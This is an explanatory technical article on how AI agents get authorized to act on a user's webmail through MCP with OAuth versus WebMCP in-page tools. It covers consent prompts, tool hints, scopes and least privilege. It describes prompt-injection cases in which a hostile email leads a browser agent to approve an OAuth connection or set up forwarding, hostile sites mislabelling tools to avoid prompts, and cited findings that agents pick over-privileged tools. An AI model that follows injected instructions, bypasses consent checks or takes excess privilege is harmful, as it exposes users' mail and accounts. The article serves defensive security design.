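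Separate credentials can carry different permissions. Alice might allow her agent only to write drafts, while the other company's server holds a grant to read, send and delete email. The webmail service checks requests only against the larger grant, so the company's server has to enforce the smaller one. A bug there could give the agent more access than she approved.

Such a server can also become a confused deputy. Suppose the company uses a single client ID at the webmail service for everyone's agents. When Alice first approves it, the webmail service stores a cookie in her browser so that she doesn't have to approve it again. An attacker then dynamically registers a client with the company's server and sends Alice a link. If she clicks it, her browser presents the cookie, the webmail service skips its consent screen, and the company's server sends a code for her account to the attacker.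 MCP therefore requires the company's server to get Alice's consent for each new client before sending her to the webmail service.

### How many servers use OAuth

The widely repeated figure that only 8.5% of MCP servers use OAuth comes from *State of MCP Server Security 2025* (Skverer, 2025), a report by the security company Astrix. Skverer's team downloaded the README files (introductory documentation) of 5,205 open-source GitHub repositories and had a language model classify the credentials mentioned in them. About 30% of the repositories did not contain real servers. The model classed 26.4% of the servers as "unknown", although their README files mentioned credentials.

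The team did not contact any running servers. Its sample also included servers meant to run on the user's own computer, which under MCP should not use this OAuth procedure. Many of the credentials were for the service behind the MCP server, as with the second grant in the example above. The figure is therefore weak evidence of how often a remote server requests an OAuth token from an agent.

Three newer papers report tests of live remote servers: the one by Zhou and colleagues, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), and *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (Sohail, 2026).

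| Study | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Skverer, October 2025 | README files from 5,205 repositories | 8.5% used OAuth, about 53% fixed keys or tokens |
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 7,973 live servers | 30% used OAuth, 29% fixed keys or tokens, 41% no authentication |
| Padilla, August 2026 | 414 live servers | 8% used OAuth |
| Sohail, September 2026 | 76 live servers from two directories | 83% refused callers without credentials |

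The results differ so much largely because the studies sampled different servers. Zhou and colleagues found servers through FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected systems, and note that they could miss servers behind content delivery networks. Of the servers Sohail reached, 86% were on Cloudflare's network, one of the largest of this kind. Zhou and colleagues may therefore have undercounted the servers that require authorization.

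Sohail's high figure mostly reflects one hosting company, Smithery, which puts its own OAuth check in front of the servers it hosts. Of the 56 Smithery servers, 53 required authorization and the other three failed to connect properly. Of the 20 servers hosted elsewhere, 10 required authorization. Sohail cautions that developers who choose Smithery may also be more careful about security. Sohail reports taking the measurements in June 2025, earlier than the other two live studies.

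Padilla searched eleven sources and confirmed 640 servers, but fully tested only 414 of them. Servers that don't require a login are easier for an outsider to test, so the OAuth figure may be too low. Padilla also notes that several common hosting platforms, unlike Smithery, don't require authentication for the servers they run.

A missing login is not always a serious exposure. Zhou and colleagues randomly sampled the open servers and found that most were tests or demonstrations, but one gave anyone access to more than 5,000 customer records, including phone numbers and home or business addresses. None of the studies weighted servers by usage, so they can't show what share of agents' calls OAuth protects.

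Servers that do use OAuth often skip some of the checks described above. All 119 that Zhou and colleagues tested had at least one flaw, and some had several. In 81 of them, the authorization server accepted requests without PKCE or with a weaker version that doesn't hash the verifier. Another check, of the redirect address, was missing or inadequate in 28 servers, and six let a client use the same code more than once. The sample isn't typical of all OAuth deployments, because the researchers chose only servers that supported dynamic registration and excluded 316 with strict corporate access controls. They attribute many of the flaws to how quickly MCP changed. It had no authentication requirement when it launched in November 2024, adopted OAuth 2.1 in March 2025 and added audience checks that June.

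## Who asks the user for consent, when, and about what

Software can ask for a user's consent when their agent connects to a website, when the agent is about to call a tool, and while a tool is running. OAuth standardizes only the connection prompt. WebMCP has no connection step, so any consent request comes from the agent's software or from the page.

The timing of a consent prompt affects what it can show Alice. When the agent connects, nobody knows yet what it will write to the plumber, so the prompt can only describe a kind of action, such as sending mail. A prompt just before the call can show the recipient and the text. But Alice may see the connection prompt once and the call prompt dozens of times a day, so she is more likely to stop reading the call prompt.

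### The OAuth consent screen

On the remote route, the webmail's authorization server shows Alice a consent screen. It typically identifies the client, the scopes it wants and the account it will use. For her agent, it might look like this:

```text
Example Agent (agent.example) wants to use alice@mail.example

It will be able to:
  - Send email as you

After you approve, your browser will go to 127.0.0.1
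[Cancel]  [Allow]
```

The service translates `mail:send` into a sentence on the consent screen. The account line matters if Alice has separate work and personal mailboxes, because she could easily connect the wrong one. The client's name is the least reliable part because the client's developer chose it, and the domain beside it is better evidence of who the client is.

The webmail service writes the consent screen, so the agent's software can't reword or hide any of the scopes. But the screen doesn't show who will receive the messages or how many the agent will send. If the client has a refresh token, Alice may not see the screen again for weeks, unless the agent needs more scopes and the client starts step-up authorization.

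An OAuth consent screen is a web page, so a browser agent can click its Allow button. If instructions in a stranger's email lead the agent to connect Alice's webmail to a "receipt organizer", the authorization server receives her session cookie and a click, and OAuth has no field that shows whether Alice or the agent clicked. A service can reduce this risk by requiring a passkey with a fingerprint or device PIN before it accepts an approval.

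### How an attacker can skip the consent screen

The webmail may skip its consent screen when another company's MCP server is a proxy that uses one client ID for everyone's agents. As in the confused deputy attack described earlier, the webmail's cookie records that Alice approved the company, but not which agent she wanted the company to serve.

The company's server therefore has to ask her about each new client itself. Under MCP's security guidance, the server keeps a record of the clients each user has approved, and its consent page names the new client, the webmail permissions requested and the redirect address. The page must not load inside another site's frame, because an attacker could disguise the Allow button there.

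The company's server could undo this protection in two ways. If it remembers approvals with its own cookie and that cookie doesn't identify the specific client, it repeats the webmail's error. The server also sets a cookie that it later compares with the `state` value. If it sets that cookie before Alice approves, an attacker could build a link that bypasses the consent page.

If each agent had its own client ID at the webmail service, the service itself could ask the user to consent to each agent. However, many services still require developers to register each client by hand, so a proxy often has only one client ID.

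### When an administrator decides

In a workplace, an administrator may decide which connections are available and leave consent to employees. OpenAI's *App Security Whitepaper* describes this arrangement for ChatGPT's business and enterprise workspaces, where only an owner or administrator can add a custom MCP app, but each employee must then link their own account, through OAuth where the app uses it.

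Enterprise-managed authorization, an optional extension to MCP, removes the employee's consent screen as well. Suppose Alice's webmail belongs to her employer. She logs in to the agent's client through the employer's identity provider, the service that handles staff logins. To access the webmail, the client sends the identity provider a request for a signed statement identifying Alice, the client and the webmail's authorization server. The identity provider issues the statement only if the administrator's policy allows it. The client then sends the statement to the authorization server, which returns an access token.

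An outsider can no longer gain access by persuading Alice to approve an unfamiliar client, because the decision isn't hers. But a mistake in the policy can affect every employee it covers, and Alice may not know that her agent has permission to send mail. The extension replaces only the connection prompt, so the agent's software can still ask her before each message.

### Pages have no connection prompt

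WebMCP does not require the browser to ask the user whether an agent may use a page's tools. The site sets the `tools` permissions policy, which the user never sees. Chrome for Developers (2026) describes no other control on access to the tools. Once the user has logged in and the page has loaded, the page's tools are available to the user's agent.

Some agents add their own consent prompts. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT asks for permission before it interacts with a website. It uses WebMCP tools only in the app's built-in browser. That browser doesn't share cookies with Chrome, so Alice may have to log in to her webmail again there. The extra login is inconvenient, but it gives her some control over which accounts the agent can reach.

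Google's agent Gemini Spark can also work through Chrome. According to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, Chrome asks once for permission to connect to Spark, and Spark then asks before every task that involves browsing. Gemini in Chrome, the browser's own assistant, asks separately before it uses Google Password Manager to sign in to sites. The password manager doesn't give Gemini the password.

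Each of these prompts covers a browser, a site, a task or a login. An OAuth consent screen can separate reading mail from sending it, but a website-access prompt covers the whole webmail site. The agent's software has to make finer distinctions when the agent is about to act.

### Approval before each call

MCP recommends that a person be able to refuse a tool call, but leaves the design of the prompt to the host application. Hosts commonly let the user allow a tool once or always. If Alice chooses "always" for the send tool, the agent may later send a message to a stranger without a prompt. The client's request to the webmail contains the same token and arguments whether or not she approved that particular message, so it doesn't show whether she did.

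Browser agents have similar prompts, which Google and OpenAI describe as follows.

| Action | Gemini in Chrome | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Use a website | aims to ask if the site has highly sensitive financial or health data | asks for permission |
| Send a message | aims to ask for confirmation | asks for confirmation |
| Change or delete data | aims to ask before modifying data | asks before deleting data |
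| Make a purchase | may ask the user to finish the payment | asks for confirmation |

Google's wording is "aims to", and Google warns that the agent might complete a purchase without permission. OpenAI's wording is firmer. Before ChatGPT shares sensitive information, it explains what it will send, where and why, and it asks for confirmation again even if the user has already approved the website or the task. Instructions from a site or its tools can't replace the user's confirmation. OpenAI also checks each tool call automatically.

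ChatGPT's confirmation rules cover clicks as well as tools. Alice's webmail has no forwarding tool, so an agent would have to click through the settings form. Google's list of actions that need confirmation includes submitting web forms, so Gemini should ask before it saves a forwarding address. OpenAI's list includes changing account permissions and sharing personal information, but it doesn't mention forwarding by name. ChatGPT would have to classify submitting the form as one of the listed actions before asking Alice to confirm.

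A consent prompt is also useful only if it describes the action accurately. Parker (2025), in *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome*, identifies prompt injection as the main new threat to browser agents. If the model that read a hostile email also writes the consent prompt, it might describe a forwarding rule as a backup setting. The agent's software can avoid this by displaying the tool's name and exact arguments. For Alice's reply, it could show the plumber's address and the full message. A button click gives the software much less to display, so declared tools should allow better consent prompts, at least on honest sites.

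### Hints about which calls need approval

Asking the user to approve every search would be tiresome, so an agent's software needs some way to tell a search from a payment. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) introduced tool hints in its March 2025 revision, which let a server mark a tool as read-only or destructive, as safe to repeat, or as reaching outside its own environment. Five proposals for more hints followed over the next year, according to a post on the MCP blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

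WebMCP has its own set. Klepper and Beaufort define three that bear on consent and safety:

- `readOnlyHint` means that the tool reads information and changes nothing.
- `untrustedContentHint` means that the tool's output may contain text the site doesn't vouch for, such as reviews or comments.
- `consequentialHint` means that the tool does something significant or irreversible, such as transferring money.

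Each is false unless the site sets it to true. Alice's webmail could label its tools like this:

| Tool | `readOnlyHint` | `untrustedContentHint` | `consequentialHint` |
|---|---|---|---|
| search | true | true | false |
| draft | false | false | false |
| send | false | false | true |

The search tool's effects don't require user confirmation, but it returns mail from strangers, so the agent should treat the results as untrusted. Calling the send tool should trigger a prompt asking the user to confirm.

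The group drafting WebMCP struggled to choose these categories. Johann Hofmann proposed a label for reversible actions at a meeting in May, according to the W3C minutes. He noted that a person can undo a draft but not a sent message, but it was unclear where a calendar invitation to other people belonged. Victor Huang thought the invitation might be both consequential and destructive. Dominic Farolino suggested explaining such cases in the tool's description to give the agent more context. Hofmann objected that the label was meant to let the surrounding software withhold or restrict some tools when it trusts the model less, not to inform the model. The participants agreed only to identify use cases, but by September Chrome was recommending `consequentialHint` to sites.

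Hofmann's distinction matters when an attacker misleads the model. The model can then ignore a sentence in a tool's description, but ordinary code in the agent's software can still require the agent to ask the user for consent whenever `consequentialHint` is true.

The site still decides whether to label a tool read-only. Chrome for Developers advises agent developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or `readOnlyHint` clearly indicates otherwise. This is safe when the label is missing, but a hostile page could falsely mark a tool as read-only to avoid a prompt. Agent-browser, a program that agents use to control a browser, is stricter. According to its documentation, a page's hints cannot bypass the host's own confirmation rules, though a false label can still cause an unnecessary prompt.

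OpenAI similarly advises developers of MCP servers that hints help ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, decide when to ask for confirmation, but that the server must still do its own authorization and validation.

Calling a tool with an accurate `readOnlyHint` can still leak private data. A search tool changes nothing, but the site receives whatever the agent types into it. An agent that had just read Alice's mail could reveal a private message to another site through a search query.

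### Questions from a running tool

Sometimes the need for user input becomes clear only after a tool has started running. The send tool might find two plumbers in Alice's address book, or detect that a message has forty recipients. On the MCP route, the server can then use elicitation to request information from the user during the operation.

Elicitation has two modes. In form mode, the server describes the fields it needs, the client displays them, and the answers go back through the client. In URL mode, the client asks the user to open a web page and complete the step there. Brandon Walderman explained at a W3C group meeting in June that the answers to a form need not reach the language model, but the agent's software can still see them. A separate web page keeps them away from the agent altogether. Form mode therefore suits a choice between two plumbers, while a password or payment belongs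 on a separate page. OpenAI tells server developers not to collect secrets through elicitation or use it to bypass normal authentication.

The webmail can also use elicitation to ask for consent, but in form mode it has to trust the client to show Alice the question. A page on the webmail's own site provides better evidence that Alice agreed, especially if it requires her passkey. A proposal for the Agent Client Protocol, which connects code editors to coding agents, would also adopt elicitation, including separate browser pages for sensitive information.

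WebMCP's mechanism for asking the user is unfinished. An early version of the *WebMCP* draft had a function called `requestUserInteraction` that let a tool pause and ask the user something. The draft described the function's purpose, but the steps for browsers to follow read only "TODO". The function also depended on the user looking at the page, so a user whose browser ran in a data center would never see the question.

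On 9 June 2026, *Replace requestUserInteraction with requestUserInput* (bwalderman, 2026) proposed `requestUserInput`, which has three modes. The "interactive" mode shows a question in the page, as the old function was supposed to do. The "form" and "url" modes work like MCP's two modes and could reach a user outside the browser.

The group discussed the modes two days later, according to the W3C minutes. Farolino was sceptical of "form" because websites, unlike MCP servers, already have web forms. He also noted that a tool can already send the browser to another page. Walderman replied that opening a page doesn't help when the browser is on a server and the user is in a chat app on a phone, so the agent has to pass the address on. Farolino pointed out that the browser can't always detect that an agent is controlling it, so it may be unable to determine where to send the request. The group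 agreed to specify "interactive" first and keep discussing the other two.

It has been slow to reach developers. Farolino objected to adding interfaces to the draft before anyone had written the steps behind them. When François Beaufort suggested removing the old interface until the group had a proper replacement, Farolino agreed and opened a change to do so. Chrome's API reference, which Klepper and Beaufort updated on 26 November, documents neither function. On 1 September, a Chrome for Developers page for site developers still listed `requestUserInteraction` as part of the draft.

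For now, a site can show its own dialog from inside the tool's function:

```js
execute: async (message) => {
  const approved = await showSendDialog(message);
  if (!approved) return "The user declined";
  return sendMessage(message);
}
```

A site can also turn an HTML form into a tool. The browser then fills in the fields, but the user has to submit the form unless the site has added the `toolautosubmit` attribute (Jones, 2026, *Designing Websites for AI Agents with WebMCP*).

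Both methods work if the agent stops and waits. But the dialog and the form's button are part of the page, so an agent that can click could press either one. At the W3C meeting in May, Benjamin VanderSloot made a related request for a guarantee that the user would always see a question raised during a tool call. A page can't guarantee this by itself, so the group has also considered making the browser responsible for it.

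### Should the browser ask?

Browsers already ask the user before a site can use the camera or location. Huang suggested a similar browser prompt for WebMCP that could be more specific about which tools the site or agent would use. The group had decided in November 2025 that it needed a threat model before it could judge the idea. The W3C minutes for 11 December record several objections.

One problem is double prompting. Alice's webmail may ask "Send this message?" and her agent may ask the same thing. A browser prompt would add a third question about the same email. Removing the duplicates requires agreement about who asks, because if the site and the agent each rely on the other to ask, Alice could get no prompt at all.

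Sites could also abuse the prompt. People tend to trust messages in the browser's own interface, but the tool's name and description come from the site. A hostile site could call a payment tool "Confirm your security settings" and have the browser display those words. Huang noted that pages register their tools dynamically, so there is no fixed list to check in advance. At the W3C meeting in May, VanderSloot added that an abusive site could send the user repeated requests. Walderman thought a more structured request would help because the browser could then identify what the site was asking for.

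James Garbutt worried that an agent's software could bypass the prompt by inserting a script into the page that performs the same destructive action without calling the tool. Even without malicious intent, a community-built MCP server might include such a script for convenience, and its users might not realize that it skipped a safeguard. Walderman accepted that anyone with access to the Chrome DevTools Protocol can do this, but argued that most people use ordinary browsers, where a prompt would still protect them. Hofmann said the specification could require conforming agents to get consent, but that web specifications don't normally dictate what a prompt looks like.

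Walderman's argument is persuasive for an agent built into Chrome or Edge, where the company that writes the prompt also controls what the agent can do. It is much weaker for hosted browsers, where the developer controls the browser through the DevTools Protocol. The webmail site has no way to distinguish a built-in agent from one in a hosted browser.

The group had not settled how to handle user consent by late summer. According to the W3C minutes, Hofmann reported on 20 August that a draft threat model existed. On 1 September, Chrome for Developers described consent management as an ongoing discussion.

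### Whether people read the prompts

Research on older permission screens suggests that many users don't read or understand what they approve. Felt and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, surveyed 308 Android users and observed 25 more in a laboratory. At the time, Android listed an app's permissions before installation, much as an OAuth screen lists scopes. In both groups, 17% of participants paid attention to the list. Only 3% of the survey respondents correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

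*My Profile Is My Password, Verify Me!* (Egelman, 2013) reports a laboratory experiment on Facebook Connect, which lets people log in to other websites by sharing data from their Facebook profiles. Egelman varied the trustworthiness of the website, the amount of data it requested and the layout of the consent dialog. None of these observably affected whether people agreed, probably because they did not read the dialogs. Yet 88% broadly understood what data the sites would collect, and 15% refused to use the service, citing privacy. Egelman attributes this understanding to participants' earlier use of the dialog. They knew in general that they were exchanging data for a login, but missed the differences between websites.

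Those differences matter most to Alice. She may understand that connecting an agent gives it access to her mail, and still miss that this agent has asked to send messages when she wanted it only to write drafts.

Most evidence about agents comes from programming. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asks by default before it edits files or runs most commands. In *Claude Code auto mode* (2026), Anthropic reported that users approve 93% of these prompts. Most of the requests may have been reasonable, so the approval rate doesn't show how often users approve without reading. To measure how well the prompts work, a study would need to count how many harmful requests users saw and how many of those they refused.

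Another Anthropic study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), found that people change how they supervise Claude Code as they gain experience. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns versus 5% for newer users. They seem to have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looked wrong.

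That habit suits programming better than email. A programmer can often restore an earlier version of a file, but by the time Alice notices a bad message, the stranger may already have it. Users might pay more attention to prompts if they saw fewer of them. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that confining Claude Code to approved files and network addresses had cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, because the agent could act within those limits without asking.

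## How narrowly each design can limit permissions

A boundary can replace some consent prompts, as it did for Claude Code, but only if something other than the language model enforces it. In Alice's case, several parties can set such a boundary. The webmail service decides what her account may do and which tools to publish. Alice decides which scopes to approve, and the agent's developer decides whether the agent can click buttons as well as call tools. Treating each decision as the set of operations it allows makes the two designs easier to compare.

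| Set | Meaning | In Alice's webmail |
|---|---|---|
| U | operations the account may perform | all six |
| R | operations that need fresh authentication | close the account |
| T | operations the published tools perform | read, draft, send |
| G | operations the granted scopes allow | whatever Alice approved |

An agent's reach is the set of operations it can carry out without further help from Alice. An agent that can also operate the page reaches about U minus R. One confined to in-page tools reaches T, provided that her account may perform those operations and none of them needs fresh authentication. One with an access token reaches T ∩ G ∩ U, the operations that belong to all three sets, if the server enforces scopes. Suppose Alice has approved only the read and draft scopes:

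| How the agent works | Reach | Operations | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calls in-page tools and operates the page | U − R | read, draft, send, delete, set forwarding | 5 of 6 |
| Calls only in-page tools | T | read, draft, send | 3 of 6 |
| Calls remote tools with read and draft scopes | T ∩ G ∩ U | read, draft | 2 of 6 |

The counts don't measure harm, since one forwarding rule can do more damage than a hundred drafts. But they show where Alice has a choice. She can withhold permission to send on the remote route, but not on the website unless the webmail builds a setting for it, because the page registers the same tools for everyone who logs in. *Known Security Issues With WebMCP*, a list of problems in an early project called MCP-B, also says that users grant OAuth scopes, while websites decide what in-page tools expose. It suggests letting users turn off individual tools and give an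 agent fewer permissions than they have themselves.

The limit of three holds only if the agent's developer prevents the agent from clicking, whereas the webmail's own server enforces the limit of two. Permissions from the two sources also combine, so if the program that holds Alice's token also controls her browser, it can perform five operations, whatever scopes she chose.

U can be larger than anyone intended. InfoQ's *WebMCP Standard Proposal for Agentic Web Actuation Now Available in Chrome* warns that a browser agent can expose a permission gap that human judgment used to hide. For example, a shop's software might let a support worker refund any order, while the worker knows company policy forbids most refunds. An agent in the worker's session can issue the same refunds but may not know the policy.

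### When a scope is too broad

Suppose the webmail offers only one scope, "full mail", which covers everything except closing the account. That scope allows every tool on the list, so the agent can perform three operations instead of two, the same as with in-page tools alone. It still can't delete mail or set up forwarding, because the remote server has no tools for them.

The service can weaken that remaining limit by adding tools. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) notes that almost all MCP hosts enable new tools automatically when a server adds them. If the webmail added a delete tool next month, an agent with the full-mail scope could use four operations, and Alice would see no new consent screen. An agent with only the read and draft scopes could still use just two.

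The same paper reports that GitHub's official MCP server has more than 90 tools, including one that deletes files, and that most hosts give users no easy way to pick a safe subset. It recommends that the host keep a list of approved tools and block any new one until a person has reviewed it.

A broad credential behind the server is more dangerous. Suppose another company runs the MCP server and holds a credential with the full-mail scope at the webmail service, while Alice's agent has only the read and draft scopes. An attacker who takes over that server can use the stored credential to call the webmail's programming interface directly, bypassing the agent's token and the tool list. If the interface offers everything the scope covers, the attacker can perform five of the six operations on Alice's account and those of all other customers whose credentials are on the server. Most of the servers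 that Zhou and colleagues tested hold a credential for another service, though some of those credentials may be narrow.

### How the client chooses scopes

Alice doesn't pick scopes from a full list. The client requests a set, and she approves or refuses it. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* says that clients should request only what they need, and sets an order for working that out:

1. Use the scopes named in the server's 401 response.
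2. If the response names none, request every scope listed under `scopes_supported` in the server's metadata file.
3. If that list is missing too, leave out the `scope` parameter, so that the authorization server has to decide.

The second step is safe only if the `scopes_supported` list is short. Under the specification, the list is meant to contain only the minimum scopes for basic functions, but its name suggests every scope the server supports. If the webmail's developers list them all and leave scopes out of the 401 response, the client will ask Alice for permission to send mail before the agent has tried to send anything.

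Step-up authorization can add scopes later. Alice's request to the agent might go like this:

| What the agent tries | Server's response | What the client then requests |
|---|---|---|
| Find the plumber's message | 401, needs `mail:read` | `mail:read` |
| Draft a reply | 403, needs `mail:draft` | `mail:read mail:draft` |
| Send the reply | 403, needs `mail:send` | `mail:read mail:draft mail:send` |

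The client adds each new scope to the earlier ones because the server's response only has to list the scopes for the current operation. If the client requested `mail:draft` alone, its new token might not let it search. But the procedure has no step for removing a scope. Although each request looked reasonable when Alice approved it, after one message to the plumber the agent can perform three operations instead of one, and it keeps that access while the grant lasts.

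The rule also tells the client to include scopes it has previously *requested*, which can differ from those Alice granted. If the authorization server let her approve reading and refuse sending, the client could request sending again when it later requests drafting.

Servers should also name all the scopes an operation needs in one response, so that the user doesn't face several consent screens in a row. They can choose the scopes based on the call's arguments, which would let the webmail require an extra scope for messages to people outside Alice's company. They must treat a broad scope as including the narrower ones. Otherwise a client with the full-mail scope would have to ask for `mail:read`, which Alice has in effect already approved.

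### What scopes cannot express

The scope `mail:send` allows any message to anyone. It doesn't limit the agent to sending one message to the plumber about Tuesday's appointment. A payment scope likewise doesn't specify an amount. A service could define a few narrower scopes, such as one for writing only to saved contacts, but it can't define one in advance for every recipient and payment amount.

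*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that permissions have to limit several things, including which tools the agent can see, whether it can call a tool the current step doesn't need, what the arguments contain, how much data goes back to the model, and how much authority the agent passes to a helper agent. OAuth scopes mainly control which operations succeed, so other software has to enforce most of these limits.

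Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension published in 2023 as RFC 9396, can cover the arguments. The client sends a parameter called `authorization_details`, which contains a list of JSON objects. Each object has a type, and whoever defines the type also defines its fields. The webmail could define one for sending mail:

```json
[{
  "type": "mail_message",
  "locations": ["https://mcp.mail.example/mcp"],
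  "actions": ["send"],
  "recipient": "plumber@example.com",
  "max_messages": 1
}]
```

The consent screen could then read "Send one message to plumber@example.com". The authorization server ties these details to the token, and the mail server checks each call against them. If a stranger's email leads the agent to write to another address, the mail server rejects the call. A bank could limit a payment to one payee and amount in the same way.

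Purpose is harder to limit because, even if the webmail added a purpose field and showed it to Alice, its server couldn't reliably tell whether a message about the appointment also reveals something private. The client also has to know the recipient before it requests permission, so each new correspondent may require another consent screen. That is about as tiresome as a prompt before each call, though here the service enforces the answer and the agent's software can't skip it.

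Few agents can rely on the RFC 9396 extension. Li, Tian and Jin (2026) explain in *OAuthHub* that changes like this are difficult because providers must alter their interfaces without breaking older programs. MCP's core authorization specification doesn't include RFC 9396 among the standards it builds on. A client and a service could agree to use it, but the standard refusal from an MCP server specifies only the required scopes.

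Another approach is to derive permissions from the user's request. *Authorization Architectures* describes a system called PAuth that works out a narrow set of permissions for each part of a task. But language is ambiguous, and a manipulated prompt may cause such a system to request more permissions than the user intended.

More simply, the webmail service could let agents' tokens send only to people in Alice's address book. This needs no new protocol, because the server already receives the recipient's address with every message. The service couldn't easily apply the same rule to in-page tools, because their requests look like Alice's own and the rule would restrict her too.

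### How broad permissions are in practice

One cause of excess permissions in ordinary OAuth apps is that developers ignore narrow scopes. *The Curious Case of the PDF Converter that Likes Mozart* (2016) examined 100 apps that connected to Google Drive. Of these, 76 requested access to all of the user's files, and 64 of the 76 could have worked with less. Google already offered a scope for individual files, which could have replaced the unnecessary permission in 48 apps.

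An app may also request more access than it needs because no suitable scope exists. Li and colleagues studied 62 apps from Google's marketplace for workplace software and judged that 50 of them (81%) requested more than they needed. In one of their examples, an Uber feature that looks for itineraries in flight confirmation emails has to request access to all of the user's messages, because Gmail's interface has no suitable narrower option.

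The two percentages aren't comparable because the 2016 study measured apps against the scopes then available, while Li and colleagues measured them against what each app seemed to need. They inferred those needs from the apps' descriptions because they didn't have the source code. A careful developer can fix the excess measured in the 2016 study by requesting narrower scopes, but only the service can fix the excess Li and colleagues measured, by offering narrower ones. An MCP server that connects to Gmail has the same scopes to choose from as any other app.

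Li and colleagues also looked at when the apps needed data. Seven needed it only during setup, 36 only when the user did something, and 19 on a schedule. Most therefore did not need a permission that works at any time. The researchers' tool keeps the broad grant in a program on the user's device. That program passes on only the data the app declared it would need. In a test, 100 participants were 56% to 78% less likely to refuse these narrower requests, so developers may benefit too. The design assumes that the user's device is trustworthy, which is less certain if an agent running on the device can access its files.

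Even a diligent developer may find no single narrowest choice. Suppose the webmail would let an agent look up the plumber's address with either of two scopes, one for the whole address book and one for the sender and subject of every message. Each allows something the other doesn't, so neither is narrower. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) finds no single narrowest choice in 30% to 33% of tasks for Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft 365, and in about 3% of tasks for Google's services. Ranking scopes by sensitivity doesn't settle the choice well. Microsoft's own scale gives the same level to a grant that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses for particular operations) and one that reaches 11.

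Alice also cannot rely on the model to choose the lesser permission when it has both. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test of 11 language-model agents in 544 scenarios. Six of the agents picked a tool with more privilege than the job required in more than 30% of cases, even though a less privileged tool was available and would have worked. This is a reason not to give an agent five operations and expect it to use only two.

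### Ways to narrow a logged-in session

A server could give a session less than the user's full authority, for example by marking it read-only in its own records, and some services might offer such a login. But an agent in the user's browser uses the same cookie as the user, so a limit on the session would apply to both. Limiting only the agent usually means giving it a different session, or none. The main exceptions are server checks before particular operations and browser limits on which sites the agent may use.

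| Method | Agent's reach in Alice's webmail |
|---|---|
| Logged-out mode | 0 of 6 |
| Separate browser profile, logged in to the webmail | 5 of 6 |
| Separate account that may only read and draft | 2 of 6 |
| Fresh authentication for deleting and forwarding too | 3 of 6 |
| Origin limits that allow the webmail | 5 of 6 |

In a logged-out mode, the agent browses without the user's cookies. It can still compare prices, but Alice's agent would see only the webmail's login page.

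A separate browser profile keeps its own cookies, so it can limit which accounts an agent can use but not what the agent can do in them. If Alice logs in only to her webmail in that profile, the agent can't use her bank session, but it can still do everything in the webmail that doesn't require her password.

A separate account can limit what a logged-in session is permitted to do. If the webmail lets Alice share her mailbox with a second account that may only read and write drafts, an agent logged in to that account can perform the same two operations as with the narrow OAuth token. The server refuses anything else the agent tries. This is the closest a logged-in session comes to an OAuth scope, but it works only where the service supports sharing at that level of detail.

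Fresh authentication enlarges R. If the webmail asked for Alice's passkey before deleting mail or setting up forwarding, an agent that could operate the whole page would reach three operations instead of five. The check works for both clicks and tool calls and needs no cooperation from the agent's developer. But many sites accept one check for several minutes, and an agent could take a different action in that time. A check tied to a single action, such as forwarding to one named address, avoids this. Alice has to put up with the extra step even when no agent is involved.

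Origin limits restrict which sites an agent can combine. Parker describes Chrome's version, which gives each task two sets of origins. The agent may read content from the first set, and may read, click and type on the second. A separate component decides whether an origin is relevant to the task, without seeing untrusted page content that might mislead it. Chrome does not show the model frames from unrelated origins. Chrome's first implementation tracked only the second set. If the model writes a web address itself, Chrome allows only known public addresses, because an agent could otherwise hide private data in the address.

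These limits should keep an agent that is answering the plumber for Alice out of her bank account. They do little inside her webmail, because once the webmail's origin is in the second set, the agent may press the forwarding button as well as the reply button.

### The dispute over separate tools for agents

The counts so far assume that each tool does what its name suggests. If a tool called "draft" sends the message, T is larger than it looks.

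WebKit, the browser engine behind Safari, formally opposed the WebMCP proposal on 11 June, according to *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* (2026). *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes WebKit's argument that an agent still has to choose a tool from a description in ordinary language, and that WebMCP's own draft says there is "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior". WebKit would prefer sites to improve their HTML and ARIA, the labels that describe a page to screen readers. Grigsby (2026), in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*, quotes Mike Wyrzykowski, speaking for the Safari team, as saying that an agent is in effect assistive technology, so it should operate a site as the user would.

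The proposal's author at Google asked in reply whether WebKit would accept tools built only from HTML forms, and what changes would make the JavaScript version acceptable. The author also argued that JavaScript tools would be thin wrappers around functions a site already has. *WebMCP's open question* objects that nothing guarantees this. The documented shopping-cart tool example calls the shop's server directly without using the page, so a broken button on the page could go unnoticed while agents kept buying.

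Farolino (2026) defended WebMCP more fully to W3C's TAG in August. He argued that AI companies had found page controls slow and unreliable for agents, and that tests by independent developers had shown WebMCP to use three to eight times fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes. He added that Apple's Siri controls Mac applications through declared actions, even though those applications are known for their accessibility. If the TAG preferred better HTML, he asked it to show evidence that better HTML would be enough.

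This is a good answer to the claim that agents don't need tools, but it doesn't make a tool's description more trustworthy. A more efficient call can still do the wrong thing. Farolino's earlier point, that the web page is the wrong layer for securing agents, is more relevant. WebMCP did not create the problem of misleading labels, since a button marked "Save draft" can also send a message. But people can see a misleading button and complain about it, while normally only the agent reads a tool's description. Tom Jones, commenting on a W3C security review in November 2025, wanted a separate layer to check the result against the stated intent.

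OAuth scopes can partly check whether a tool does only what it claims, if different parties run the tool and the check. Suppose another company's "draft" tool secretly tries to send messages. If its OAuth grant covers only drafts, the webmail service refuses to send them. An in-page tool that tried the same thing would succeed, because the user's session cookie covers both drafting and sending. Scopes don't help if the webmail service itself is dishonest, because it can send messages regardless of what the token allows.

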